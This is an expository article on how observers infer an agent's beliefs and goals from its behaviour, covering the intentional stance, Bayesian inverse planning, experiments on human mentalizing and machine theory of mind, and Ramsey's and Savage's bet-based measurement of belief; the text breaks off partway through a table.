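# How observers infer an agent's beliefs and intentions from its strategic behaviour

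## What does it mean to read beliefs and intentions from conduct?

What an agent does depends on what it wants and what it believes, and observers cannot see either directly. Reading beliefs and intentions from conduct means inferring them from the agent's actions. Juries do this when they decide whether a killing was deliberate, intelligence analysts when a neighbouring army moves, and card players throughout a game. Researchers now do it with AI systems. The agent may be a person, a state, an animal or a machine, and the observer is whoever draws the inference.

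A woman who leaves home on a grey morning without an umbrella may think the day will stay dry. She may also expect rain and not mind getting wet, or expect rain, hate it, and believe that a colleague is about to pick her up at the door. A neighbour at the window sees the same thing in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. An objection going back at least to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm is that no belief can be defined by the behaviour that goes with it, because that behaviour changes with the person's other beliefs and desires.

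Most of the terms can be defined using this case. The woman's *belief* about rain is how likely she thinks it is. Her *preference* is which outcome she ranks higher, such as free hands over dry hair. Economists and computer scientists often represent preferences as numbers, which they call utility or reward. An *intention* is an outcome she acts to bring about. If she leaves the umbrella behind to keep her hands free, she intends the free hands and only foresees the wet hair. Lawyers and psychologists have their own tests for this distinction. Her *policy* is the full rule for what she does in each situation, such as on dry mornings, on wet mornings or when she is late. The neighbour has seen what she does in only one of these situations. Her *capacity* is what she would reliably achieve if she tried.

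### The intentional stance

The best-known account of how people predict one another comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies. In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do. For example, one can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails and one has to return to the physical stance.

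The intentional stance is for cases where both of these are impractical. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to credit the agent with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend, and even that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs (that the friend said so, that the friend is usually reliable). The observer attributes familiar desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, along with desires for whatever the agent regards as a means to these.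 The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the standard as circumstances require.

This method predicts that the woman at the door will take the umbrella, because the sky is grey, she has looked at it, and people mostly dislike getting soaked. When she does not, the neighbour has to give up the belief or the desire attributed to her, or the assumption that she was paying attention. Dennett's steps go from the agent's situation to its action. Reading conduct means reversing them, which is harder because the stance includes no rule for choosing which assumption to drop.

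Even when used to predict acts from beliefs and desires, the intentional stance seldom picks out a single act. Dennett notes that in a typical chess position it narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. It will not predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though it can support a confident prediction that the trader will not buy utilities today.

### Seeing purposes that are not there

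People take this stance towards almost anything. Dennett's examples range from clams to thermostats, and he recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. Dennett considers such an attribution worth making only if it yields predictions that the observer did not already have. One could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but everybody already knew that it would stay put and made up the belief and desire to fit.

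People attribute intentions without first applying that test. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked a first group of 34 only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story, commonly one about two men and a woman. The remaining viewer described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

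Two further groups were told to interpret the shapes as persons, so the fact that nearly all of them did is only weak evidence. Their answers do show how much detail viewers will add. Of the 36 people in the second group, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, bullying or something similar. Half thought the film showed two men fighting over a woman, while one saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late. The third group, of 44 people, watched the film in reverse, and their stories varied far more.

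In Heider and Simmel's film, the disc's movement into the "house" looks the same whether the disc is hiding, being pushed or looking for something. Most viewers thought it was hiding because the triangles were fighting at that moment. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers inferred the motive from the surrounding events, not from the movement alone, and the same applies to the umbrella.

Probably not all of the viewers believed that the triangles had minds. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" to describe the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated, and some viewers may have done the same. Somebody had also moved the cardboard shapes frame by frame, so the motion did reflect a design, though it was that person's rather than the triangles'. Still, a vivid impression of purpose is evidently easy to produce, and an observer should not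 count the impression as evidence.

Observers can make the same mistake about creatures that do have purposes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining leads to the garden, though it looks like a trick. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the better guess.

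### Real state or useful description?

When an attributed belief does pass the lectern test, philosophers disagree about what the observer has found. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accept the core of the representational view, that believing something means, in the central cases, having a representation of it in the mind. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an inner language of thought. If that is right, a good enough look inside the woman's head could settle what she thought about the rain. At the other extreme, Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to do away with beliefs.

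Dennett takes a middle position, arguing that beliefs are perfectly objective but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern them. He imagines a Martian who predicts human movements from physics alone. In his example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, repeats the news that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will pull into the drive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and touch of the brakes along the road. Since the human makes it from a few words, he or she must have seen a pattern that the Martian missed.

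In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that such a pattern is real when some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. For example, a grid of 900 dots might form black and white bars, with a few dots out of place. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these" is shorter than listing the colour of all 900 dots. On this view, talk of beliefs is a compressed description of conduct, with some noise left over.

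More than one compressed description can fit the same behaviour, however. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run and treat their wrong predictions as noise. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Brown is right on that occasion, but Jones may have been right just as often when Brown was wrong. Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact that makes either interpretation the true one. A realist like Fodor would answer that there is such a fact, in Ella's brain.

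It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ten years earlier, Dennett had called radically different but equally good readings "practically negligible" for human beings, and Ella is a thought experiment. He also accepts that some readings are wrong. An observer can recognise them by the implausible stories needed to defend them, such as that someone mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates.

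The dispute has resumed over language models, the AI systems that produce text. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows Dennett in arguing that if treating these systems as agents is useful, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. *AI and World Models* (2026) replies, in effect, that language models contain no beliefs and that users are following an instinct. Heider and Simmel's film makes that instinct plausible, but people would have it whether or not the model had beliefs, so it cannot settle whether the model has them. The sceptic also needs a theory of belief, since *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the viable theories which tie belief to behavioural dispositions or to successful interpretation all imply that language agents have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the question by using the term "quasi-belief". *On and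 Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) explains that a quasi-belief is whatever an interpretation-based theory would call a belief, with no claim that it is a real one. Quasi-beliefs are enough for an observer who wants to predict what a system will do next.

### Weighing one explanation against another

Whatever beliefs turn out to be, the neighbour still has several explanations and one observed act. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, supplies the arithmetic. Give each explanation a starting probability (the *prior*). Ask how probable the act would be if that explanation were true (the *likelihood*). Multiply the two, then divide by the sum of the same products over all the explanations:

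P(explanation | act) = P(act | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(act)

Say the neighbour thinks it equally likely that the woman expects rain and that she expects a dry day. The neighbour also supposes that she leaves the umbrella behind nine times in ten when she expects dry weather, and two times in ten when she expects rain. She leaves without it. The probability that she expects a dry day rises from 0.5 to

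(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The figure of two in ten assumes that she dislikes getting wet. If the neighbour learns that she enjoys walking in the rain, the 0.2 might become 0.9. The calculation is then 0.45 ÷ 0.90, which is 0.5 again, so the neighbour has learned nothing from the act about what weather she expects.

Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two often allows a decent guess at the third. With animals, observers can fairly safely assume the desires (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so actions can reveal beliefs. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. More observations do not always help, and there are proofs of how far an observer can separate goals from beliefs using choices alone.

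### When the agent cares what the observer thinks

Unlike the woman with the umbrella, a poker player has a large stake in what observers conclude. Game theorists use the word *type* for the private facts about a player, such as the cards in a hand, the strength of an army or the aims of a government. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by switching while the others keep theirs. In games with private types, the standard versions of equilibrium also require players to update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

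Strategic behaviour changes how much an act reveals. If players bet only on strong hands, a bet would prove strength and opponents would fold. A player with a weak hand would then gain by betting too, so betting only on strong hands is not an equilibrium. If players instead act the same way whatever their cards, which game theorists call *pooling*, the act is equally likely with every hand, and observers keep the probabilities they began with. To judge a bet, an opponent therefore needs some idea of the player's whole policy, including what the player would have done with different cards.

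### Competence and performance

Reading beliefs and intentions from conduct assumes that the agent could have acted otherwise. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A tired or distracted speaker makes grammatical mistakes even when she knows the grammar perfectly well. The same distinction applies to abilities in general, and the capacity to act otherwise is a kind of competence.

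One failure is weak evidence of incapacity, since the agent may have been careless, badly equipped or unwilling. Success is usually stronger evidence of capacity, but it can also come from luck or a memorised answer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports a dispute of this kind about language models, whose impressive performance some researchers attribute to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the system's settings, its tools and its limits on text or queries among the conditions of a test. Changing any of these can also change the score, even if the model stays the same.

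The woman at the door may not own an umbrella. If so, she would have left without one whether or not she expected rain or minded getting wet, and her neighbour can't infer either from her behaviour. An observer therefore wants to know what the agent can do, as well as what it wants and believes.

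## How does an observer work back from actions to goals and beliefs?

The neighbour who saw the woman leave without an umbrella had to guess how often she would do that when she expected rain, and how often when she did not. In *inverse planning*, the observer estimates these frequencies with a model of how the agent plans. For each goal and belief the agent might have, the observer works out what a roughly rational planner would do, then uses Bayes' rule to favour the combinations that would have led to the observed actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand one another, developing an earlier version from the same researchers' *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others *theory of mind*, and inverse planning is now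 a standard model of it.

### From a plan to an action, and back

The observer starts by listing the goals the agent might have and the beliefs it might hold, and gives each combination a prior probability. The next requirement is a likelihood for each action. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, use the common formula:

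P(action | goal, belief) = exp(−β × cost of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

The cost of an action is the total cost of reaching the goal by the best route that begins with it. This cost depends on what the agent believes, so someone who thinks a bridge is closed will count the long way round. The function exp is the exponential, and the minus sign makes higher-cost actions less likely. If β is 1, an action whose cost is one step higher than another's is about 37% as likely, and one whose cost is two steps higher is about 14% as likely.

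The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action for its goal. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more often. At any finite β, poor choices keep some probability. An observer who gave them none would have to rule out the agent's true goal after a single mistake.

Bayes' rule then turns the planner around. The calculation is the same as for the umbrella, with one factor for each action seen so far (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to", which leaves out the final division):

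P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(first action | goal, belief) × P(second action | goal, belief) × …

Take an agent at a junction that is heading for either A or B. A left turn leaves it 2 steps from A or 4 from B, and a right turn leaves it 4 steps from A or 2 from B. If it wants A and β is 1, the probability that it turns left is

exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 0.018) ≈ 0.88.

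If the agent wants B, the probability of a left turn is 0.12. With equal priors, a left turn therefore makes it 88% likely that the agent wants A. If β is 0.1, the same calculation gives exp(−0.2) ÷ (exp(−0.2) + exp(−0.4)), or only 55%. The observer would have to see this careless agent make ten such turns towards A, and none towards B, to be as confident as after one turn by the careful agent. An observer who overestimates β will therefore be too sure of the agent's goal.

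So far the agent has known where A and B are. Now suppose it may believe either that A is on the left and B on the right, or the reverse, and that all four combinations of goal and belief start out equally likely. If β is 1 and the agent turns left, the probability that it wants A and thinks A is on the left rises to 44%, as does the probability that it wants B and thinks B is on the left. The other two combinations fall to 6% each. The probability that the agent wants A is still 50%, and so is the probability that it thinks A is on the left, so the observer has learned which goal and belief are likely to occur together but nothing about either one separately.

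The agent's next action can show what it wanted and believed. If it reaches the end of the left-hand path, finds B there and stays, it probably wanted B all along. If it turns round instead, it probably wanted A and was wrong about where A was.

### The food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested people on situations of this kind. A hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

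People who watch this conclude that the student likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. An observer who took his goal to be whatever he walked towards could not infer that he prefers Mexican food, because the Mexican truck never appears.

The researchers model the student as a planner who sees only what is in his line of sight (formally, he solves a partially observable Markov decision process). He updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses actions by the exponential rule. He gets a different utility from each truck and loses a little utility with every step. The model then infers his tastes and his original belief from his path.

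In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations that varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. After each one, they rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed at first that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers generated 78 scenarios and analysed 73, leaving out five in which no rational agent would have taken the path shown.

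They compared the full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. NoCost assumes that the student doesn't mind how far they walk. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and predicts people's ratings from cues such as whether the student moved towards a truck, using weights fitted to those ratings.

The second experiment reversed the problem. Its 176 participants could not see the food carts, which now sold Afghani, Burmese and Colombian food, and had to work out from the agent's path which cart was where. They knew that he liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and that either of his top two carts might be closed. In one case he looks at the north spot, walks on until he can see the west spot, then goes back to the north one to buy lunch. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani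 in the west and the Colombian in the east. This makes sense if he went looking for something better than Burmese food, found his favourite cart closed and saw no point in looking further.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
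|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing beliefs from the model also made it worse at predicting judgements of desire, as one would expect if people infer the two together. Without beliefs, it is hard to explain why the student would walk round a building and then come back. Removing the effort of walking from the model had a similar effect, because a detour is only good evidence of a strong preference if walking takes effort.

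The results for belief support the theory less strongly. MotionHeuristic matched people's judgements of belief about as well as the full model did, so we cannot conclude from the first experiment alone that people infer beliefs by inverting a plan. Baker and colleagues respond that the heuristic's predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation within either. The second experiment is stronger evidence for the theory, because the heuristic did much worse than the full model there despite having 48 fitted weights.

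All these figures measure agreement with other observers. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no real tastes, so nobody could check whether the participants were right. Baker and colleagues suggest that such inferences may well be accurate for people moving towards food, which humans do efficiently. They add that people may make the same assumption of rationality in areas where others plan poorly.

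People also seem to judge when watching somebody is worth the time. Ying and colleagues built a game in which players must find out which of several wizards holds an amulet. On each turn, they can either search for themselves or watch another character who usually knows the answer but may be after a different treasure. A model that inferred the character's goal and beliefs, and weighed the value of watching against the time it took, predicted how long people watched with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 across four experiments. In an earlier version of this work, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), participants on one map watched for 2.9 steps on average, about as long as the character took to change direction in a revealing way. When the researchers added two more wizards, so that the same change of direction was no longer conclusive, participants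 watched for 7 steps.

The planner can also account for social relationships. If Alice and Bob share several dishes at a restaurant, a standard model infers that each wanted to taste several. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds their relationship as a feature of the situation that makes joint actions easier or harder, much as a wall can make a route harder. The observer can then consider how close Alice and Bob are, as well as how hungry they are.

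### Planners that make mistakes

The exponential formula treats every mistake as a failure to take the best route after working it out, but people often haven't worked it out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models mistakes as a result of limited planning. Its agent looks for a route until it reaches a randomly drawn search limit, follows the partial plan it has found to a promising spot, and then searches again from there.

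The observer simulates many imagined agents, each with a goal and a partial plan. It gives more weight to those whose plans fit the real agent's actions, and extends a plan only when the real agent has gone past the end of it. This saves a lot of computation because the observer doesn't have to find the perfect plan for every possible goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their observer in settings that include a maze with three coloured gems, some locked doors, and keys that each work only once. In one example, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. Some older methods cannot explain this mistake because they assume that the goal is always achievable. The observer rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it. It settles on blue when the agent unlocks the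 wrong door, because only an agent that wanted the blue gem and had not thought far enough ahead would have used the key there.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of which involved a detour or a failure. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with those of a method based on noisy actions, a large gap but from a very small sample. On one path, the agent turns back for a key that it needs only for the blue gem. The noisy-action method still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it treats turning back as another random error.

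The new method was also tested on paths whose true goals were known. In a simulated computer intrusion with 20 possible goals, it ranked the right one first 87% of the time by the halfway point. In the gem maze, it did so 74% of the time after three-quarters of the path. A noisy-action method scored 33% there, no better than chance, because its calculations never converged. That method reached 80% when it was given the paths in advance, which no real observer could have. On paths produced by five human players, the new method was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word-building puzzle.

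These agents plan badly but have accurate beliefs about the world. An observer using the method can attribute a wasted key to short-sightedness, but not to a false belief that another key lay behind the door. An observer who allows for both must distinguish between more explanations, and estimating how far ahead an agent plans is itself a problem.

The method is also limited to a short list of goals that somebody has written down, and the list can be wrong. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, interviewed nine people who had watched a computer agent learn to cross a frozen lake full of holes. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". Its reward contained nothing about safety, but it had to stay out of the holes to reach the exit.

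### Observers trained on other agents' paths

Inverse planning needs someone to supply the map, the costs and the list of goals. A neural network can instead learn regularities from the recorded behaviour of many agents. ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early example. After training on several kinds of agent, it could predict what a new one would do from a handful of its actions. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) warn in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* that such networks may rely on shortcuts, patterns that happen to give the right answer in training without any reasoning about mental states.

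Their own experiment gives an example of a shortcut. An agent walks towards a Japanese restaurant, discovers that it is closed and goes back to eat at a Chinese one. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o a list of 20 possible preferences. When asked directly, it gave the right answer (Japanese first, Chinese second, Mexican third) a probability of 1.2%. They then had it estimate how likely each move was under each preference and combined the estimates by Bayes' rule, which raised the probability to 48.4%. Two other prompting methods made the model more confident that the agent liked Chinese food best, since that was what it ended up eating.

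GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better when asked directly. Its mistake is still a useful example because the model inferred the agent's preference from the final choice and ignored what the agent had known at the start. The same division of labour now appears in robotics. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares those predictions with what the person did.

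Starace and Soule (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Multi-modal Approaches to Complex Player Profile Classification*, tested how well a trained network could infer a character's outlook from its actions. Language models played a text-based dungeon game in roles that each combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, speed or wanderlust) with one of the nine moral alignments from *Dungeons & Dragons*, which run from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". At first the best network identified 75% of motivations and 30% of alignments. In later work with a larger dungeon and more revealing choices, they identified 98–100% of motivations but only 34% of alignments; guessing would get 11% of alignments right.

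The researchers call the alignments "belief systems", but an alignment describes what a character values, not what it takes to be true, so the result concerns two kinds of preference. Their explanation is that one act can serve many values. A character who helps a merchant may be kind, may be following a rule, or may be planning to rob the merchant later. Cruelty has fewer innocent explanations, and the network identified evil characters 43% of the time on average, compared with 31% for good ones. When the researchers raised the share of rooms with moral dilemmas, which test a character's values, from 30% to 81%, the accuracy of one type of network rose only from 19% to 23%.

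The near-perfect score for motivations is partly due to the design of the game, which included treasures meant to separate the motivations. A heavy golden idol, for example, attracts characters who want wealth and puts off those who want speed. The researchers had also discarded games in which the model strayed too far from its role. Both networks were trained on games played by a single language model, Llama 3.1-8B. When Starace and Soule tested them on three other models playing the same roles, accuracy fell to about 60% for motivations and to between 11% and 22% for alignments. Much of what the networks had learned was evidently specific to the way Llama 3.1-8B plays these roles.

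Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians walking to 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend class. All were open, but a pedestrian might wrongly believe that up to five were closed. The researchers gave a network ten of the pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones and the first part of the current one. The network estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from these, then used both estimates and the current path to predict the destination.

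Halfway along the path, the network's first guess at the destination was right 36% of the time and an inverse planner's 35%, compared with about 4% for random guessing among 24 places. By the end of the path, the planner was right 93% of the time and the network only 56%. The planner had a large advantage because its designers had given it the rule by which the simulated pedestrians moved, and a complete path that is close to the shortest route usually fits only one destination. Early in a walk, when the path fits many destinations, knowing a person's habits helps predict the destination about as much as knowing how people walk.

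The network was much worse at finding false beliefs. Its F1 score was 33%, which combines the share of places pedestrians wrongly believed were closed that it found with the share of its "closed" verdicts that were correct. It correctly inferred 76% of all the open-or-closed beliefs, but that figure overstates its ability because pedestrians believed most places were open.

### Why beliefs are harder to recover than goals

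A goal affects almost every step of a walk, while a belief affects only the choices that depend on it. If a pedestrian wrongly thinks the library is closed but had no plans to go there, the mistake doesn't change the path. Doering and colleagues found that a version of their network with no estimate of beliefs predicted destinations almost as well as the full one. They also edited the network's estimates by hand. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with a preference for another kind of place moved the prediction towards such places by roughly 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the real destination as "believed closed" lowered its probability by only about 2 points.

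Even when a false belief changes the path, the trip looks ordinary. Somebody who thinks the usual café is closed walks to another one, just as somebody who prefers the other café would. The observer can tell the difference only by knowing the person's habits, which is why the network compares older trips with recent ones. Goals also tend to end in something visible, such as an arrival or a purchase, whereas no comparable event confirms a belief. There are also more beliefs to consider, since a pedestrian with 24 places to go has 24 possible destinations but more than 16 million possible beliefs about which places are open (the simulation used ten of them).

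Beliefs also change during the action. In the food-truck story, observers are judging what the student believed before he could see the far spot, so only the first part of his walk is direct evidence. Baker and colleagues found that changes in the layout of the buildings hardly affected people's judgements of what the student liked, but did affect their judgements of what he had believed. Their model showed the same pattern: among scenarios of the same type, its inferences about beliefs varied three times as much as those about desires. This is presumably because the length of a detour affects how confident he must have been to attempt it.

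More data of the right kind helps with some of these problems. When Doering and colleagues gave their pedestrians more false beliefs, the network got better at detecting them, though beliefs remained harder to recover than desires. Other problems may have no solution. Smith and colleagues point out that many similar beliefs can yield identical predictions in every situation the observer cares about, and some combinations of goal and belief provably fit equally well with everything an agent would ever do.

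The best remedy is to know the agent's goal already. Participants in the second food-truck experiment had been told what the agent liked, so they could work out from his path what he had seen at places hidden from them.

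## Can choices alone reveal both what an agent wants and what it believes?

Unlike the participants in the second food-truck experiment, an observer usually doesn't know the agent's preferences in advance and has to infer both preferences and beliefs from the same choices. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls this the problem of "the simultaneous determination of belief and desire". The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage each showed how to solve it using choices between bets, if the agent meets certain conditions.

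### Measuring both with bets

Ramsey's method, published in 1931, begins with an event that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands in another room. Suppose she would rather have a holiday than a book. One bet pays her the holiday on heads and the book on tails, and another pays the reverse. If she has no preference between the bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the algebra, in which p is the probability of heads and U is utility:

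U(holiday) × p + U(book) × (1 − p) = U(book) × p + U(holiday) × (1 − p)

Since the two prizes have different utilities, the sides are equal only if p is 0.5. The observer does not need to know either utility.

An observer can then use the coin to compare differences in utility. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then going from B to A must be worth as much to her as going from D to C. Enough comparisons like this produce a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

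With a scale of utilities, the observer can measure the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the book is at 0, a dinner at 3 and the holiday at 10. The agent is indifferent between having the dinner for certain and a bet that pays the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the book if it doesn't. Then 3 = 10 × p, where p is the probability she assigns to rain, so p is 0.3. This assumes that rain would not make the holiday, the book or the dinner better or worse.

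In Savage's 1954 theorem, the observer infers beliefs first, from bets. If an agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if she draws a red card, she thinks rain is more likely. The observer can turn this ordering into numerical probabilities by comparing rain with many other events of finely graded likelihood. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates chooses as if she multiplied the utility of each consequence by its probability, added the results for each option, and took the option with the highest total. His third postulate requires her preference between two prizes to stay the same whatever happens. His fourth requires that the size of the prize never changes which event she would rather bet on.

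The theorem does not prove that she does this arithmetic in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says another formula might match her psychology better, but favours this one as the best explanation of her preferences.

### When a prize is worth more in one outcome than another

The economist Robert Aumann challenged Savage's method in a letter published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops the letter's example. In this example, Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks her chances are. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

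Suppose his choices show that £1 payable if she survives is worth one and a half times as much to him as £1 payable if she dies. Here are three explanations:

| Chance she dies | Value of £1 if she dies | Product | Chance she survives | Value of £1 if she survives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

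Only the product of probability and value affects his choices, and 0.5 times 2 equals 0.25 times 4. He may think her chances are even and expect to enjoy money less as a widower, or he may think the operation is fairly safe but expect to need money more if he has to manage alone. Savage's method gives the probabilities in the third row because it assumes that £1 is worth the same to him whether or not she survives.

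Observing more bets would not separate what the bettor believes from what he wants. For each outcome, one can multiply the probability by any positive number and divide the value of money by the same number, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The new probabilities and values imply exactly the same preferences among bets. Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, since the value of the prize depends on the state of the world in which he receives it.

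Sometimes the bets do show that something is wrong. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that a sum of money would be worth only its square root to him. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying, and he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. At a stake of £100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the other bet. At £9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death. His choice changes with the stake, which violates Savage's fourth postulate. If he would instead turn ascetic after her death and prefer less money to more, he would violate the third.

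In other versions of the example, Mr Smith satisfies every postulate, but the method still gets his beliefs wrong. If he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died, the method puts her chance of survival at two in three. If he would be too devastated to care about money, he will never bet on her death, and the method implies that he thinks it impossible. Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer only that he gives some probability above zero to any event he will bet on. We cannot even tell from his bets which of two events he thinks more likely. Ramsey's method does not solve the problem either.

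Savage replied that Aumann should have treated "£50 and she has died" and "£50 and she has survived" as different prizes, each with its own fixed utility. But Savage's theorem requires preferences among all possible ways of assigning prizes to states, so Mr Smith would have to rank an option that gives him "£50 and she has survived" if she dies. Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

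An observer who only wants to predict Mr Smith's bets can use the products of his beliefs and values without separating them, as some decision theorists recommend. His wife needs to separate them because she wants his opinion as a surgeon. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking him about imaginary lotteries with stated odds. He might compare an even chance of "£50 and she has survived" or "£10 and she has died" with another such lottery. Because the question supplies the odds, his answer depends only on how much he values each outcome. The observer can then divide these values out of the products to find his beliefs.

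*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) sets out the conditions under which this works. His preferences over ordinary bets and his preferences over imaginary lotteries must each satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the two sets must agree within each state. The method also depends on his answers to questions about choices he could never face, since nobody can offer him his wife's survival as a prize. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way.

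### When the agent may also plan badly

The Mr Smith example assumes that he acts sensibly on his beliefs and values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It also assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer would add nothing.

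The woman who left without an umbrella also has a policy, which covers every kind of morning. It fits each of these descriptions:

| How she plans | What she wants | Why she does what she does |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | To do exactly what her policy prescribes | It is the best option by her own standards |
| Perfectly badly | To do anything else | It is the worst option by her own standards |
| She ignores her wants | Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |

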